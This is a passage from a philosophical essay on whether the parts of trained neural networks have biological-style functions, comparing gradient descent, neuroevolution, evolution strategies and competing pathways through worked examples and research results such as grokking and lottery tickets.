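| Random batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All pictures at once, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times longer, with gentler changes in learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each step | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a penalty added to the loss and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

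The penalty steers the network away from weights that would change a lot if it were trained on some small group of pictures. Earlier mathematical work had suggested that random sampling has this effect on average, so Geiping and colleagues were using the penalty to replace an effect of randomness with a fixed rule.

The computer still flipped and cropped the pictures at random during training. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered versions of every picture in advance and trained on this fixed collection. Apart from rounding errors, the starting weights now determined the rest of training. The network reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% when trained on random batches from the same collection.

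Two of their other results suggest that randomness was not the important factor. Accuracy was still 95.25% when they used the same batches in the same order on every pass. When they instead trained on all the pictures at once and added random noise to the gradient, accuracy was only 61.41% with one kind of noise and 79.25% with another.

These experiments do not rule out that randomness matters when it is present, because functions depend on actual history and two networks can reach the same accuracy by different routes. But if random sampling were what made gradient descent a form of selection, the network with 95.20% accuracy could have functions that the one with 95.11% lacked, simply because its training images had been shuffled.

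Later work gives randomness a larger role in some respects. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that randomness and the finite size of the steps together create forces that govern which internal representations a network learns. For language models, *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that stochastic gradient descent can compete with Adam, a more elaborate method that adjusts the step for each weight. This requires small batches and careful tuning of two additions: momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps, and a limit on the size of the gradient. The paper attributes the importance of batch size to noise in the gradient. The experiment that used all the data at once would be hard to repeat on a language model. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), for example, each model went through its training text only once, so putting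 the whole text in a single batch would have allowed only one step.

None of this supplies rivals. Noise can influence where a network ends up without any variant losing out to another.

Something closer to selection occurs when the steps are large, and it doesn't depend on randomness. In *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, Wang and Roberts (2025) study learning rates above the threshold at which training becomes unstable. Modern networks often perform best at such rates, and they found that the instability drives networks towards flatter regions of the loss, where they do better on new examples. Their explanation concerns networks with many weights, but one weight is enough to show why curvature matters. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in the first example closes a tenth of the gap at each step. If the loss curved 30 times as sharply, each step would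 overshoot the bottom and double the gap, so the weight would leave the valley.

Here a network enters some states and leaves them because of what they are like, while it stays in others. This is differential persistence among real states rather than possible ones. But the network stays in place because the loss around it is flat, like the ball that came to rest in a dip in the tray. It would be strange to conclude that the network's weights are *for* being in a flat region.

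### Functions from learning, without selection

Gradient descent on a single network therefore fails the tests of Neander, Hull and colleagues, and Garson. It passes Arthur's test only with generous allowances, and Arthur's account is not a theory of function. But trained networks may still have etiological functions, because some etiological theories don't require selection.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed one of these to explain how inner states can represent things. Shea agrees that Wright's formula is too broad, but lists the processes that count instead of looking for a single stricter formula. A system's output is a *stabilised function* if producing it has helped to keep it going in one of three ways:

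- by contributing to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- by contributing, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it;
- by helping an individual organism to survive.

Shea lists learning from feedback as a separate item, so he doesn't need to show that it involves copying, rivals or selection, or that evolution gave the learner the relevant goal.

One of Shea's examples is very close to gradient descent. People who put on goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees at first miss when they reach for a target, but over a series of attempts their aim adjusts until they can touch it again. Each reach corrects for the direction and size of the previous miss. They don't reach in all directions and repeat whatever works. Shea also allows that an outcome can become more likely because the learner achieved something *near* it. This deals with the problem that the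 one-weight network had never produced an output of 1 before training led it there.

Shea also requires the outcome to be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater doesn't meet this requirement, because it shakes in the same way whatever happens. Shea calls a robust outcome a *task function* if it has also been stabilised or if somebody designed the system to produce it.

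The one-weight network doesn't meet this requirement because it receives only one input. There is a much stronger case that a network that recognises cats from different angles and in different lights meets it. The stuck unit gets no function because producing its output never helped, even though the output persists. This is the right result, and a theory based on persistence alone has trouble delivering it.

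One drawback of Shea's theory is that stabilised functions belong to the outputs of a whole system, so they don't by themselves make a group of weights *for* detecting curves. Shea also doesn't offer the theory as an account of functions in biology. And the list depends heavily on the word "learning". Shea takes the category of learning from feedback from the behavioural sciences and does not say exactly what separates it from other processes that correct themselves. The tea is not on the list, and gradient descent plausibly is, since the definition covers learning in a *system* and mentions organisms only in connection with survival. But a critic could fairly ask what principle includes one and excludes the other, because the arithmetic is the same for both.

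If we accept the theory, a network's function may differ from what its developers intended. An output usually starts a chain of effects, and Shea counts only the effects that contributed directly to stabilising the output. When a monkey learns to reach for a grape, getting the grape counts but moving its arm does not. For a network that labels pictures, training depends directly on whether its answer matches the label in the training set. Whether the animal is really a cat affects training only through that label. If the labellers had consistently called small foxes cats, the network's function would include calling small foxes cats.

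## A network changed by random mutation

Gradient descent doesn't involve competing variants, because the computer calculates each step instead of trying out alternatives. But one can also train a network by trial and error. In the simplest version, the computer adds a small random number to each weight, runs the altered network on the training examples and compares its loss with the loss before the change. If the loss hasn't gone up, the computer keeps the new weights. Otherwise it restores the old ones and tries another random change. This is a form of *neuroevolution*, which trains networks by mutation and selection.

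In the one-weight network, the weight starts at 0 and the loss is 0.5. A mutation of +0.1 lowers the loss to 0.405, so the computer keeps it. A mutation of −0.1 raises the loss to 0.605, so the computer discards it.

This process meets most of the requirements that gradient descent failed. Whole networks vary, and each mutant is a copy of its parent with small changes. The computer runs both parent and mutant. A mutant with a higher loss leaves no descendants, and one that the computer keeps becomes the ancestor of every later network. This satisfies Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition of selection, and the networks form the family of copies that Millikan's theory requires. Only Neander's definition still doesn't apply, because it is about the genotypes of organisms.

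The order of events is also right. With random mutation, the network first produced its output at a weight of 0.1, and the computer then kept the weight because of that output. Under gradient descent, the output at a weight of 0.1 came too late to explain why the weight was 0.1.

Garson's theory is harder to satisfy, because it requires several individuals that use a common resource. Parent and mutant compete for a single place, but it is unclear whether a place is a resource, as it was for the rocks in their hollows. A *genetic algorithm* is a better candidate. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) describes how the computer tests a population of networks, then makes the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers. If each generation has a fixed size, places in it are limited in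 much the way that nesting sites are.

### Small mutations lead downhill

Random mutation and gradient descent are closely related, though they look like opposites. In the one-weight network, about half of all small mutations raise the weight, which lowers the loss. The computer keeps these and discards the rest, so the weight rises towards 1. With many weights, each surviving mutation moves the network slightly downhill, towards lower loss, and also sideways at random. Over many mutations the sideways movements tend to cancel, while the downhill ones add up.

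In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a single network and mutated all its weights at once by adding independent random numbers from a bell curve. The network can have any structure, but its loss must depend only on its weights, with no element of chance. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise. The average over many runs from the same starting point follows gradient descent itself.

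If the computer keeps every mutation that doesn't raise the loss, the speed of training hardly depends on how steep the loss is, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Whitelam and colleagues also studied a more lenient rule from physics, which keeps a harmful mutation with probability e^(−β × increase in loss), so a larger β makes the rule stricter. Under this rule, the network on average follows the path of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

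They tested this in simulations. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a wave, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same weights as gradient descent. But individual runs can differ greatly from the average. Under the lenient rule, they did not look much like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs did. The match also fails when mutations are too large, although the network may still learn.

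Mutation can also free the stuck unit from the previous section, whose weight gradient descent left at −1. Mutations that keep the weight below zero don't change the loss, so the computer keeps them, and the weight drifts until it happens to become positive. This takes longer with smaller mutations, so it doesn't contradict a result about the limit of very small ones. But with mutations of any realistic size, selection can solve a problem that gradient descent can't.

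### Averaging instead of choosing

*Evolution strategies* use many mutants at once. In the versions that engineers now apply to large networks, the computer repeats three steps:

1. It makes a number of variants of the current network, each with different random changes to its weights.
2. It runs every variant and gives it a score, which is higher when the variant does better.
3. It multiplies each variant's changes by that variant's score, averages the results and moves the current network's weights in that direction.

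This average approximates the gradient. Suppose that the current weight is w and each variant has a weight of w + σε, where σ is the size of the perturbations and ε is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For small σ, the curve of scores is nearly a straight line, so:

score(w + σε) ≈ score(w) + σε × slope

Multiplying by ε gives ε × score(w) + σε² × slope. Over many variants, ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, so the first term disappears and the second becomes σ × slope. Dividing by σ leaves the slope. With many weights, the random changes are independent of each other, so the effects of the other weights' changes cancel on average and the calculation gives each weight's own slope.

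The one-weight network can be used to check this. The score is the negative of the loss, −(1 − w)²/2, and w starts at 0. A perturbation of +0.1 scores −0.405 and one of −0.1 scores −0.605. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the distance of 0.2 between the two variants gives 1, which is the slope at 0. The result is exact because the score is quadratic, so its curvature lowers both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

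For other curves, the perturbations have to be small, and larger networks need smaller ones. Changing each of a billion weights by about 0.001 moves the network a distance of about 32. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that the average approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights. If σ shrinks more slowly, the gap between the average and the true gradient can grow without limit, even for some smooth scores.

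Averaging is a less straightforward kind of selection than keeping the better network. The computer discards every variant, good or bad. Usually it also subtracts the average score from each variant's score before averaging, so a variant that did worse than average has a negative score, and the network moves in the opposite direction to that variant's mutations. No animal influences the next generation by having its features reversed. The new weights are also a blend that nobody has tested. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight in the example moves from 0 to 0.01, a value that neither variant had.

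Still, the variants actually run, and their scores cause the change. Subtracting the average score also makes each variant's influence depend on how the others scored, which is part of what Garson requires.

### Mutating language models

For years, evolution strategies seemed impractical for large networks. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 variants per step. The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two methods that score the model's own answers and use gradients to make the better ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct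 answers for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before | Better of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, training with GRPO sometimes made it produce nonsense symbols unless they added a large enough penalty for diverging from the original model. Training with the evolution strategy did not, even without the penalty. They suggest that the evolution strategy favours weights that still score well after small changes, so it is less likely to settle on a trick that works only at one exact setting.

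Sarkar and colleagues, by contrast, used up to 1,048,576 variants per step. They trained a small language model from scratch using only whole-number weights, which ordinary gradient descent can't adjust by tiny amounts. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional network trained by gradient descent with the same batch size, but needed about 180 times as much computing time. With only two variants per step, the method did much worse. They also used it to raise the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 7% to 33% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

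To make such populations practical, they built each random change from a few short lists of numbers instead of drawing a separate number for each weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that this shortcut slightly alters the average path, except when the loss is quadratic. Other researchers have chosen evolution strategies because what they want to score is hard to optimize with gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for instance, the score depends on how a model's answer relates to a separate answer about what it knows.

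So training by mutation works on language models, but with 30 variants and billions of weights, the average is a very rough estimate of the gradient. Suppose that a network has two weights and only the first affects the score, with a slope of 1. The computer tries raising both weights by 0.1 and lowering both by 0.1. The first variant does better, so the calculation gives a slope of 1 for both weights. The computer would also have to try variants in which the weights move in opposite directions to show that the second weight makes no difference. Until then, the second weight changes because its change was in the same variant as a useful one, much as the heaviness of the polar bear's coat came along with its warmth. Many of the changes may therefore have no function, even in training by selection.

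Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found this on a large scale. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO. When they trained on each task separately, the two methods reached broadly similar accuracy. On Countdown, for example, the evolution strategy got 75.1% after 100 steps and GRPO 74.5%. But in the sequence of four tasks, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

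Nearly all of this extra movement was a random walk through changes that don't affect the task. If no weight mattered at all, the expected squared distance would be:

(learning rate)² × steps × number of weights ÷ population

With a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 variants, this gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. For a score that rises in a straight line, Hoy and colleagues' formula implies that less than a hundred-millionth of the squared movement in one step is along the gradient. That was still enough to learn the task.

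The routes also had different side effects. After all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a more serious loss of earlier abilities, which it attributes partly to the size of the weight changes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result came from one model, one training task and one other test, and that nobody has established that moving the weights further causes forgetting.

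Small networks can differ in this way too. Midler and Pan Vazquez trained two networks to balance a pole, one with a genetic algorithm and the other with gradient descent. Both balanced it perfectly, but their responses to 10,000 randomly chosen situations followed significantly different distributions. This doesn't prove that the training method caused the difference, since two networks trained by gradient descent from different starting weights might also respond differently.

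### What a shared formula leaves out

The law that Frank derives from the Price equation covers evolution strategies as well as natural selection and gradient descent. In the example with two variants, half of the population has a weight of +0.1 and half has −0.1. Individuals with +0.1 leave an average of 1.1 offspring, and those with −0.1 leave 0.9. The +0.1 type then makes up 55% of the population, and the average weight rises from 0 to 0.01. Frank's formula gives the same increase by multiplying the slope of success, 1, by the variance, 0.01. With the same slope, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 also moves a single weight from 0 to 0.01.

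According to Frank, one law can cover processes with and without a population because the frequencies of different types add no further information about how the average changes. This holds once we know the slope, the variance (or whatever replaces it) and any bias and noise. But it also means we can't tell from the law whether there was a population, and on a selected-effects theory we need to know that.

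*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026) draws a stronger link between evolution and gradient descent. It calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative" because the law sorts the parts of an algorithm without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. Grimmer also thinks Whitelam and colleagues' result is of no scientific use to evolutionary biologists, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics. Grimmer instead begins with a large population that reproduces asexually, with random mutations and differences in fitness. If we follow a group of similar members within that population, the group's average takes a gradient step up the logarithm of fitness, with the group's variance as the learning rate.

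The variance of the group keeps changing, so Grimmer allows us to switch to following a smaller group within it. Choosing that smaller group at random adds noise, which to a close approximation must satisfy:

variance of the noise = variance of the mutations − growth in the group's variance

With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates Darwinian evolution. Adam, the more elaborate method mentioned earlier, also needs a change to how it handles momentum.

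The derivation starts with birth and death, so the connection is more than a resemblance between formulas. However, ordinary training doesn't add the required noise, and even with the noise, the computer tracks only an average and a variance. It never creates or tests the individuals they describe, and Grimmer treats the division into groups as mere bookkeeping. If functions depend on what ancestors actually did, this calculation doesn't supply them, because its ancestors are imaginary.

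### The same path with a different history

These results suggest an argument that the parts of networks trained by gradient descent do have functions. Suppose that training by mutation gives a network's parts functions. Gradient descent follows the same path on average, can end with practically the same weights and is guided by the same loss. It then seems arbitrary to say that one network's parts have functions and the other's don't. Garson argued against requiring copying in a similar way, on the grounds that retention explains the same things as copying does.

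In the one-weight network, the argument holds without averages. If the computer tries weights 0.1 above and 0.1 below the current one at every step, and uses a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, exactly as it did under gradient descent. The only difference is that the computer finds the slope by running two variants instead of by calculus.

The obvious reply is that etiological theories are about what actually happened, and the average of 1,000 runs is not the history of any network. Even an exactly shared path isn't enough, since a random number generator could also produce 0, 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. For language models, the premise of a shared path is doubtful anyway, because Hoy and colleagues' results show that the actual path can be almost entirely random drift.

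A defender of the argument can answer that the random number generator is a bad comparison, because the loss has no influence on it. In both mutation and gradient descent, the weight rises because raising it lowers the loss. This is a good answer, so repeating "actual history" is not enough. We need to say how the two histories differ and why the difference matters.

The difference appears when the loss changes in a way that the slope at the current weight doesn't predict. Suppose the network malfunctioned whenever its weight was above 0.05, so that its loss jumped to 5. A mutant with a weight of 0.1 would malfunction when it ran, and the computer would discard it. Gradient descent would still move the weight to 0.1, because the slope at 0 would be the same as before. So the computer keeps a mutant because of what it did, whereas a gradient step depends on a prediction of what the next network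 will do. When the loss is smooth and the steps are small, the prediction is accurate and the two paths agree, but gradient descent still adopts the new weight without first running the network with it.

This seems enough to defeat the argument on a selected-effects theory, since gradient descent tests no network with the new weight before adopting it. But an evolution strategy doesn't test its new weights before adopting them either. If a trait's own past effects must explain it, then traits produced by an evolution strategy have no functions either. The alternative is to accept that success by *similar* variants is enough, which is reasonable, since offspring are rarely exact copies of their parents. The remaining difference is that an evolution strategy actually runs worse alternatives, which lose influence as a result, and gradient descent doesn't.

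This difference matters much less to anyone who doesn't think that functions require selection. On Shea's theory, for instance, a network trained by either method could have functions for the same reason. The argument from equivalent paths is therefore most convincing to people who already accept a theory like Shea's, but they don't need it because their theory already allows networks trained by gradient descent to have functions.

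## Pathways that compete inside one network

Training by mutation creates altered copies of a network, which compete with one another. Gradient descent makes no copies, but pathways within a single large network may compete instead. The network starts with far more weights than its task requires, all set at random, and some groups of weights, or pathways, will by chance already do something slightly useful. Training could then strengthen some of these pathways at the expense of others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* proposes roughly this, and adds that the selection happens only once, because training doesn't renew the supply of random pathways.

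The proposal matters because Shea assigns stabilised functions to the outputs of whole systems, so competition between pathways is the most promising way to give functions to a network's parts. But on Garson's theory, the useful pathways would have to grow relative to others, not just in absolute terms.

### Two pathways and one error

Suppose that a network has two pathways, each with an input of 1. In each pathway the signal passes twice through the same weight, u, so the pathway's strength is w = u². Each pathway also has a fixed usefulness, s, which is how much one unit of strength adds to the output:

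output = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂

The right answer is 1, and r is the remaining error, or 1 minus the output. If the loss is half the square of r, its slope with respect to u is −2sur. With very small steps (a limit that mathematicians call gradient flow), u therefore rises at a rate of 2sur. Since w is the square of u, it rises 2u times as fast as u does:

growth of w = 4 × s × w × r

A pathway grows faster if it is more useful, if it is already large, and if there is more error left to remove. Each pathway has its own usefulness and size, but both pathways share the remaining error.

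Suppose the pathways have usefulness 1 and 0.5, and both start with a strength of 0.01. The first always grows twice as fast as the second in proportion to its size, so when the first has grown 95-fold, the second has grown only by the square root of 95, or just under 10-fold. The error is then zero and growth stops, with strengths of about 0.95 and 0.10.

In a one-layer version, each pathway is a single weight and grows at a rate of s × r, regardless of its size. The second pathway gains half as much as the first, and they end at about 0.80 and 0.40. So most of the inequality in the first version comes from pathways growing in proportion to their size.

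The experiment with the covered eye suggests removing the first pathway and training the second alone. The second pathway then grows to 2 in either version. So it stayed small before because the first pathway removed the error, not because it couldn't do the job.

Still, the second pathway ended up larger than it began. Nothing has died out yet. That changes with *weight decay*, a common addition to training that continually shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size. Suppose that each weight shrinks at a rate of 0.1:

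| Version | More useful pathway | Less useful pathway | Less useful pathway, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2 |
| One layer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Two layers, weight decay | 0.95 | 0 | 1.8 |
| One layer, weight decay | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.4 |

In the third row, the less useful pathway disappears. Since u shrinks at 10%, w shrinks at 20%, and the first pathway stops growing when 4r equals 0.2, at an error of 0.05. At that error, the second pathway gains only 10% while losing 20%, so it shrinks towards zero, though it would have survived on its own.

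### Is the remaining error a resource?

Garson's 2024 definition requires the pathways to share some resource, and the training examples did not seem to qualify. The error on those examples is a better candidate. A pathway needs error to grow, and as it grows it leaves less error for its rival.

Without weight decay, a pathway needs error to grow, but it keeps the strength it has reached even if the error falls to zero. A competing pathway can therefore limit its growth but can't threaten its survival. With weight decay, a pathway needs continuing error to replace the strength it loses, much as an animal needs food. Two-layer training with weight decay therefore fits the definition well, but plain gradient descent fits it only if limited growth counts as a worse prospect of persisting.

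The definition may now be too generous. Suppose two channels drain the same hillside. Running water deepens one channel, which then captures more of the water, and the shallower one silts up. The channels are of the same type and affect each other by drawing on a common supply, yet the silted channel hasn't malfunctioned. Garson could deny that a channel *uses* water, as with the rocks and their hollows, but it is hard to think of a sense in which a pathway uses error and a channel doesn't use water. I think this is a problem more for the definition than for the pathways, but it also affects anyone who relies on the definition to give pathways functions.

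### Memorising and general solutions

The clearest evidence of such competition comes from networks that learn *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. A network can memorise the answers to its training examples, or it can learn a general method that also works for other pairs of numbers. In *grokking*, the network memorises the answers first and learns the general method much later.

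In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. They used all the training pairs at every step, rather than a random sample. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

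They then worked out the general method. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using five circles at once. Each circle has its own *frequency*, which is how many times the numbers wind around it before they return to the start. Each frequency gives a wave of scores over the possible answers, and the waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

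Knowing the method, Nanda and colleagues could follow it through training:

- *Up to pass 1,400*, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- *From 1,400 to 9,400*, the general method formed, and the answers to the training pairs came to depend on it more and more. Accuracy on other pairs stayed low.
- *From 9,400 to 14,000*, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and accuracy on other pairs shot up.

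Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

The two-pathway example predicts this if the less useful pathway has a head start. Suppose the more useful pathway begins at 0.0001 and the other at 0.01. Without weight decay, they end at 0.61 and 0.78, so the less useful one remains larger. With weight decay, the more useful pathway eventually displaces the other, however far behind it starts.

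Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose essentially this explanation. On their account, the outcome depends on *efficiency*, or how strongly a pathway can drive the output for a given total size of weights. A memorised solution has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general method stays equally efficient. The general method should therefore win above some critical number of examples, and memorising should win below it. In their simulation of two competing pathways, the general pathway replaced the memorising one late in training if it was more efficient but slower to learn, and never grew if it was less efficient.

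Their most informative experiment reverses grokking. They trained a network on all the pairs until it had the general method, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero. The subset contained nothing new, and the general method already answered every pair in it correctly. The method therefore can't have faded through failure or disuse, but because something more efficient replaced it. The final accuracy also did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which fits the two-pathway example, where weight decay affects how quickly a pathway loses but not which one.

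Near the critical dataset size, a network can keep both solutions. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with a clear mixture of the two. In another experiment, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no general method to find, and treated the resulting networks as pure memorisers. Memorising can evidently survive weight decay when there is no general method to compete with it. The experiment is close to training the weaker pathway alone, although changing the answers also changes the task. A cleaner test would keep the true answers and block only the general method.

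Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to favour efficient solutions.

Something similar may happen in language models. *In-context learning* is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input text rather than rely on what its weights have stored. Varma and colleagues describe work by Singh and others in which in-context learning appeared and stored knowledge later replaced it. With weight decay, in-context learning stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains this too, because copying a pattern from the text is a general method that needs weights of the same size however much there is to know. This is a hypothesis, and a strategy could also fade because training destroys something that both strategies need.

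### Winning tickets and lucky frequencies

Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) did much to popularize the idea that training picks out lucky groups of weights. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained the smaller network. They usually repeated this many times, deleting about a fifth of the weights each round.

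Frankle and Carbin started with a network of 266,000 weights for recognizing handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With only 3.6% left, it did about as well as the original. The starting values were important. When they kept the same 21% of connections but gave them new random starting values, learning took 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. They called the successful subnetworks *winning tickets*.

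Deleting weights is a kind of selection, since some weights last and others don't, but Frankle and Carbin did the deleting, after training; gradient descent did not. Their hypothesis is only that a network contains a subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that could learn well alone. They also suggest that gradient descent finds such a subnetwork, but they call this an "untested conjecture". Their results are also compatible with training that improves every part of the network without any part holding back another. Testing whether the winning ticket holds back the other weights would require deleting it from the start and checking whether they did better than they had alongside it.

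Modular addition offers a more direct view, because researchers know in advance that the candidates are frequencies, and the random starting weights contain a little of each. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the frequencies as species and found that only three to five usually survived. Those that started stronger were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers confirmed that initial strength affected survival by altering the starting weights. Frequencies they made much stronger than the others survived nearly every time, and those they made much weaker rarely did. When they removed weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise.

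Does a frequency that prevails in this way have a function? It helps to produce right answers, and it would have faded if it hadn't. But other frequencies would have been about as helpful, and it prevailed over them because it was larger at the start, which is more like genetic drift than selection. Such outcomes arise easily. In the two-pathway example, if the signal passed through three equal weights instead of two, then with weight decay the larger of two equally useful pathways would eliminate the smaller. On Buller's strong theory, where selection must favour a trait over alternatives, the frequency's usefulness explains why it prevailed over useless patterns of weights, but not why it prevailed over other frequencies.

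Recent work gives usefulness a somewhat larger role. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network with 512 middle units that does addition on a 23-hour clock, which allows 11 frequencies. Each unit started with a mixture of all 11 and ended with one. They proved, for a simplified network with small starting weights, that which frequency wins depends on how large it is at the start and how well its wave in the unit's incoming weights lines up with its wave in the outgoing ones. A badly aligned frequency contributes less to the right answer and so grows more slowly. Alignment is therefore a difference in what the frequencies do, so a frequency that wins by alignment has a better claim to a function than one that wins by size.

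In the early stage that He et al.'s proof covers, each frequency in each unit grows independently of the others, although the paper describes them as competing. The two-pathway example begins in the same way. While both pathways are tiny, the error stays close to 1, and the more useful pathway grows faster without affecting the other. It removes enough error to hold the other back only later. By Garson's standard, the early growth is therefore construction and not selection, though it may determine which frequency or pathway wins once selection starts.

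### Can pathways be counted?

A population needs members, which the examples so far have assumed, but the one-layer version gives no basis for that assumption. Whenever the first weight gains 1, the second gains 0.5, so we could define pathway A as the two weights rising together in that proportion, and pathway B as the first rising by 1 while the second falls by 2. B has no effect on the output, because 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 is zero, and training never changes it. On this description, one pathway grows and the other does nothing, so they do not compete. The arithmetic is the same on this description and the original one, and nothing in the training favours either.

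In the two-layer version, by contrast, each pathway's growth depends on its own size and the shared error. If we mix the pathways as before, each mixture's growth depends on the sizes of both original pathways. So one division of the weights is simpler than the others because of how training works, not because of an analyst's taste. Whether such a division exists seems a fair test of whether pathways are individuals.

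Frequencies do well on this test, at least early in training. It is less clear which population they belong to, and whether any are eliminated depends on the answer. In the experiments of He and colleagues, 10 of the 11 frequencies lost out within each unit, but all 11 survived across the 512 units. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple one-layer networks learned every available frequency, while one-layer transformers, the type that Nanda and colleagues studied, learned far fewer. Different training settings could also lead to different methods.

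Frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two it still did badly, and with three its loss was close to zero. This isn't a serious objection on Garson's definition, which allows members of a population to cooperate. But "survival of the fittest" is a misleading description, because a frequency's fitness depends partly on which others are present.

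The memorising and general solutions are harder to separate. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found two largely distinct groups of units in networks that learned to judge whether a few relevant digits contained an odd or even number of ones. A small group grew rapidly and came to dominate the output, while the rest slowly shrank. But on He and colleagues' account of modular addition, the early memorising network already contains the winning frequencies, along with many others that are still growing, and weight decay then prunes the others. If so, the memorising solution is largely the general one before pruning, and the competition would be among the frequencies rather than between the two solutions.

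The doubts are stronger for language models. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) looked for competing subnetworks in a model trained to judge how one sentence bears on another. It deleted parts of the model in different ways and compared the subnetworks that still worked. Some generalised partly to unfamiliar sentences and others not at all, so they might have been competing. But they shared many *attention heads*, the parts that carry information between words. Twelve subnetworks that each kept a random 30% of the heads would almost never all share even one. Since the subnetworks share these heads, none can have won them from the others. Smaller pathways might still compete inside those heads, but nobody can count them the way one can count frequencies on a clock.

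### Not every ability has its own history

Even if some pathways do win real contests, it doesn't follow that everything they do is a function. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, warns against assuming that each thing a system can do results from its own process of optimisation. The warning is aimed at neuroscientists who train a network on some task and then treat it as a model of how the brain does that task. People can play chess, for example, although evolution didn't optimise their brains for it. Similarly, a scientist who modelled a light bulb as a device for giving off heat would design a radiator, and would miss why the bulb has a thin wire in a glass tube.

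Modular addition networks have side effects of this kind. Under idealised conditions, He and colleagues calculated the score that the network gives to every possible answer. For 3 + 5 on the 23-hour clock, the right answer, 8, gets the highest score. But 6 and 10, the doubles of 3 and 5, also get raised scores, about half as far above the rest as the score for 8. The winning pathways produce these false peaks just as the heart produces its thumping. Training favoured those pathways because they raise the score of the right answer, despite the false peaks they also produce.

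Other abilities come from how engineers built the network. He and colleagues found that a network that had memorised 3 + 5 could also answer 5 + 3, even if that pair was not in its training set. It got almost every other unfamiliar pair wrong. Their network adds its two inputs at the first step, so it processes 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically. This ability could appear without competition between pathways.

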